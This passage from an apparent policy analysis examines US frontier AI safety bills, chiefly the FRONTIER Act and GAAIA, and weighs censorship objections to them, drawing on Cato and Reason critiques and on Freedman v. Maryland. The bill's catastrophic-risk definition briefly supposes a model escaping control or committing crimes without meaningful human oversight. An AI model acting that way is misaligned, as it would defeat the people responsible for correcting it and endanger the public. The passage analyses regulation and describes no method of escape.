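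Censorship does not seem to have been the deciding objection to any of the frontier safety bills. Preemption did the most damage to GAAIA and made the first FRONTIER Act unpopular with some Democrats. The Senate talks broke down over testing and the strength of the rules. Johnson stalled the House bills by refusing to act before the election, citing innovation and China. Some of Trump's allies in venture capital also accused the leading developers of seeking rules in their own favour. That accusation fits the FRONTIER Act poorly, because most of the bill's duties fall on what Representative Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, called "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

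This record has two weaknesses. Senators negotiated in private and may not have given their real reasons in public. More importantly, sponsors had learned from 2024, and a senator has little reason to call a bill censorship if its sponsors have already removed everything about misinformation and bias. The censorship charge may have influenced what sponsors were willing to propose even though senators rarely raised it as an objection. If so, it could have hurt civil rights advocates more than people worried about catastrophic risk, since sponsors had the most reason to leave out provisions on discrimination.

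### Drafting choices that answer the charge

The most important choice was to define the danger narrowly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The Secretary of Commerce could not suspend a chatbot under this definition for giving thousands of people false advice about vaccines, however many fell ill. The bill also excludes information already available in a similar form elsewhere, so explaining what is in a chemistry textbook would not count.

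The Cato Institute's main criticism, published in June, was of GAAIA, but part of it also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Cato feared "collateral censorship", in which a developer blocks lawful answers to be safe. It argued that required disclosures, compliance costs and strict auditors each push a developer towards caution, even if no official asks for it. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because they can lose their licences if models they approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

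Cato wanted content-neutral standards that suppress nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms. The FRONTIER Act has such a list but no neutrality clause. Standards can't be fully neutral when the information itself is dangerous, since a test for help with biological weapons has to look at what the model says. A rule against assessing a model's political, religious or scientific opinions would be easier to write and would barely reduce safety.

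Whether a duty of care threatens speech depends on the harms it covers. In October 2025 the libertarian magazine Reason criticised another Hawley bill, the AI LEAD Act, whose definition of harm included emotional distress and the "distortion of a person's behavior". The magazine noted that courts had not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI companies from a duty of care over such harms. The Senate negotiators' duty of care would apply to catastrophic risks, so it would give courts much less reason to examine ordinary conversations.

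A power to block models needs further limits. *Freedman v. Maryland* required film censors to prove their case and get a prompt decision from a court. The FRONTIER Act sets short deadlines and makes the Secretary of Commerce justify a provisional order, but at a hearing inside the department rather than in court. A developer can go to court earlier if it claims that the power itself is unconstitutional. The wording leaves unclear whether it could also argue at that stage that a particular order was meant to suppress its speech. Anthropic's draft comes closer to *Freedman* because a judge decides first. Congress could combine the two by allowing an emergency order for a few days and requiring the government to persuade a court to extend it.

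Cato also wanted limits on the president's other powers, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order issued any other way. But an official could try to avoid this requirement by giving a different reason, such as a general concern about foreign access.

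The bills did least about informal government pressure on AI companies. GAAIA would have required the Secretary of Commerce to study it, which Cato considered inadequate because the subject had already received years of research and congressional investigations. Cato preferred requiring officials to disclose their communications with AI companies, except for classified or private information. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on such pressure. Within a week of GAAIA's release, Cruz and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act, a separate bill on the issue.

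A ban on officials pressing companies to change lawful answers would address the complaint more directly than disclosure, but the ban could be enforced only if someone discovered the pressure. Disclosure makes that discovery possible without requiring proof that an official caused a particular answer. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they could not show that kind of causation. Disclosure would also have let the public see what Trump's officials said to the six companies before the companies agreed to his accord.
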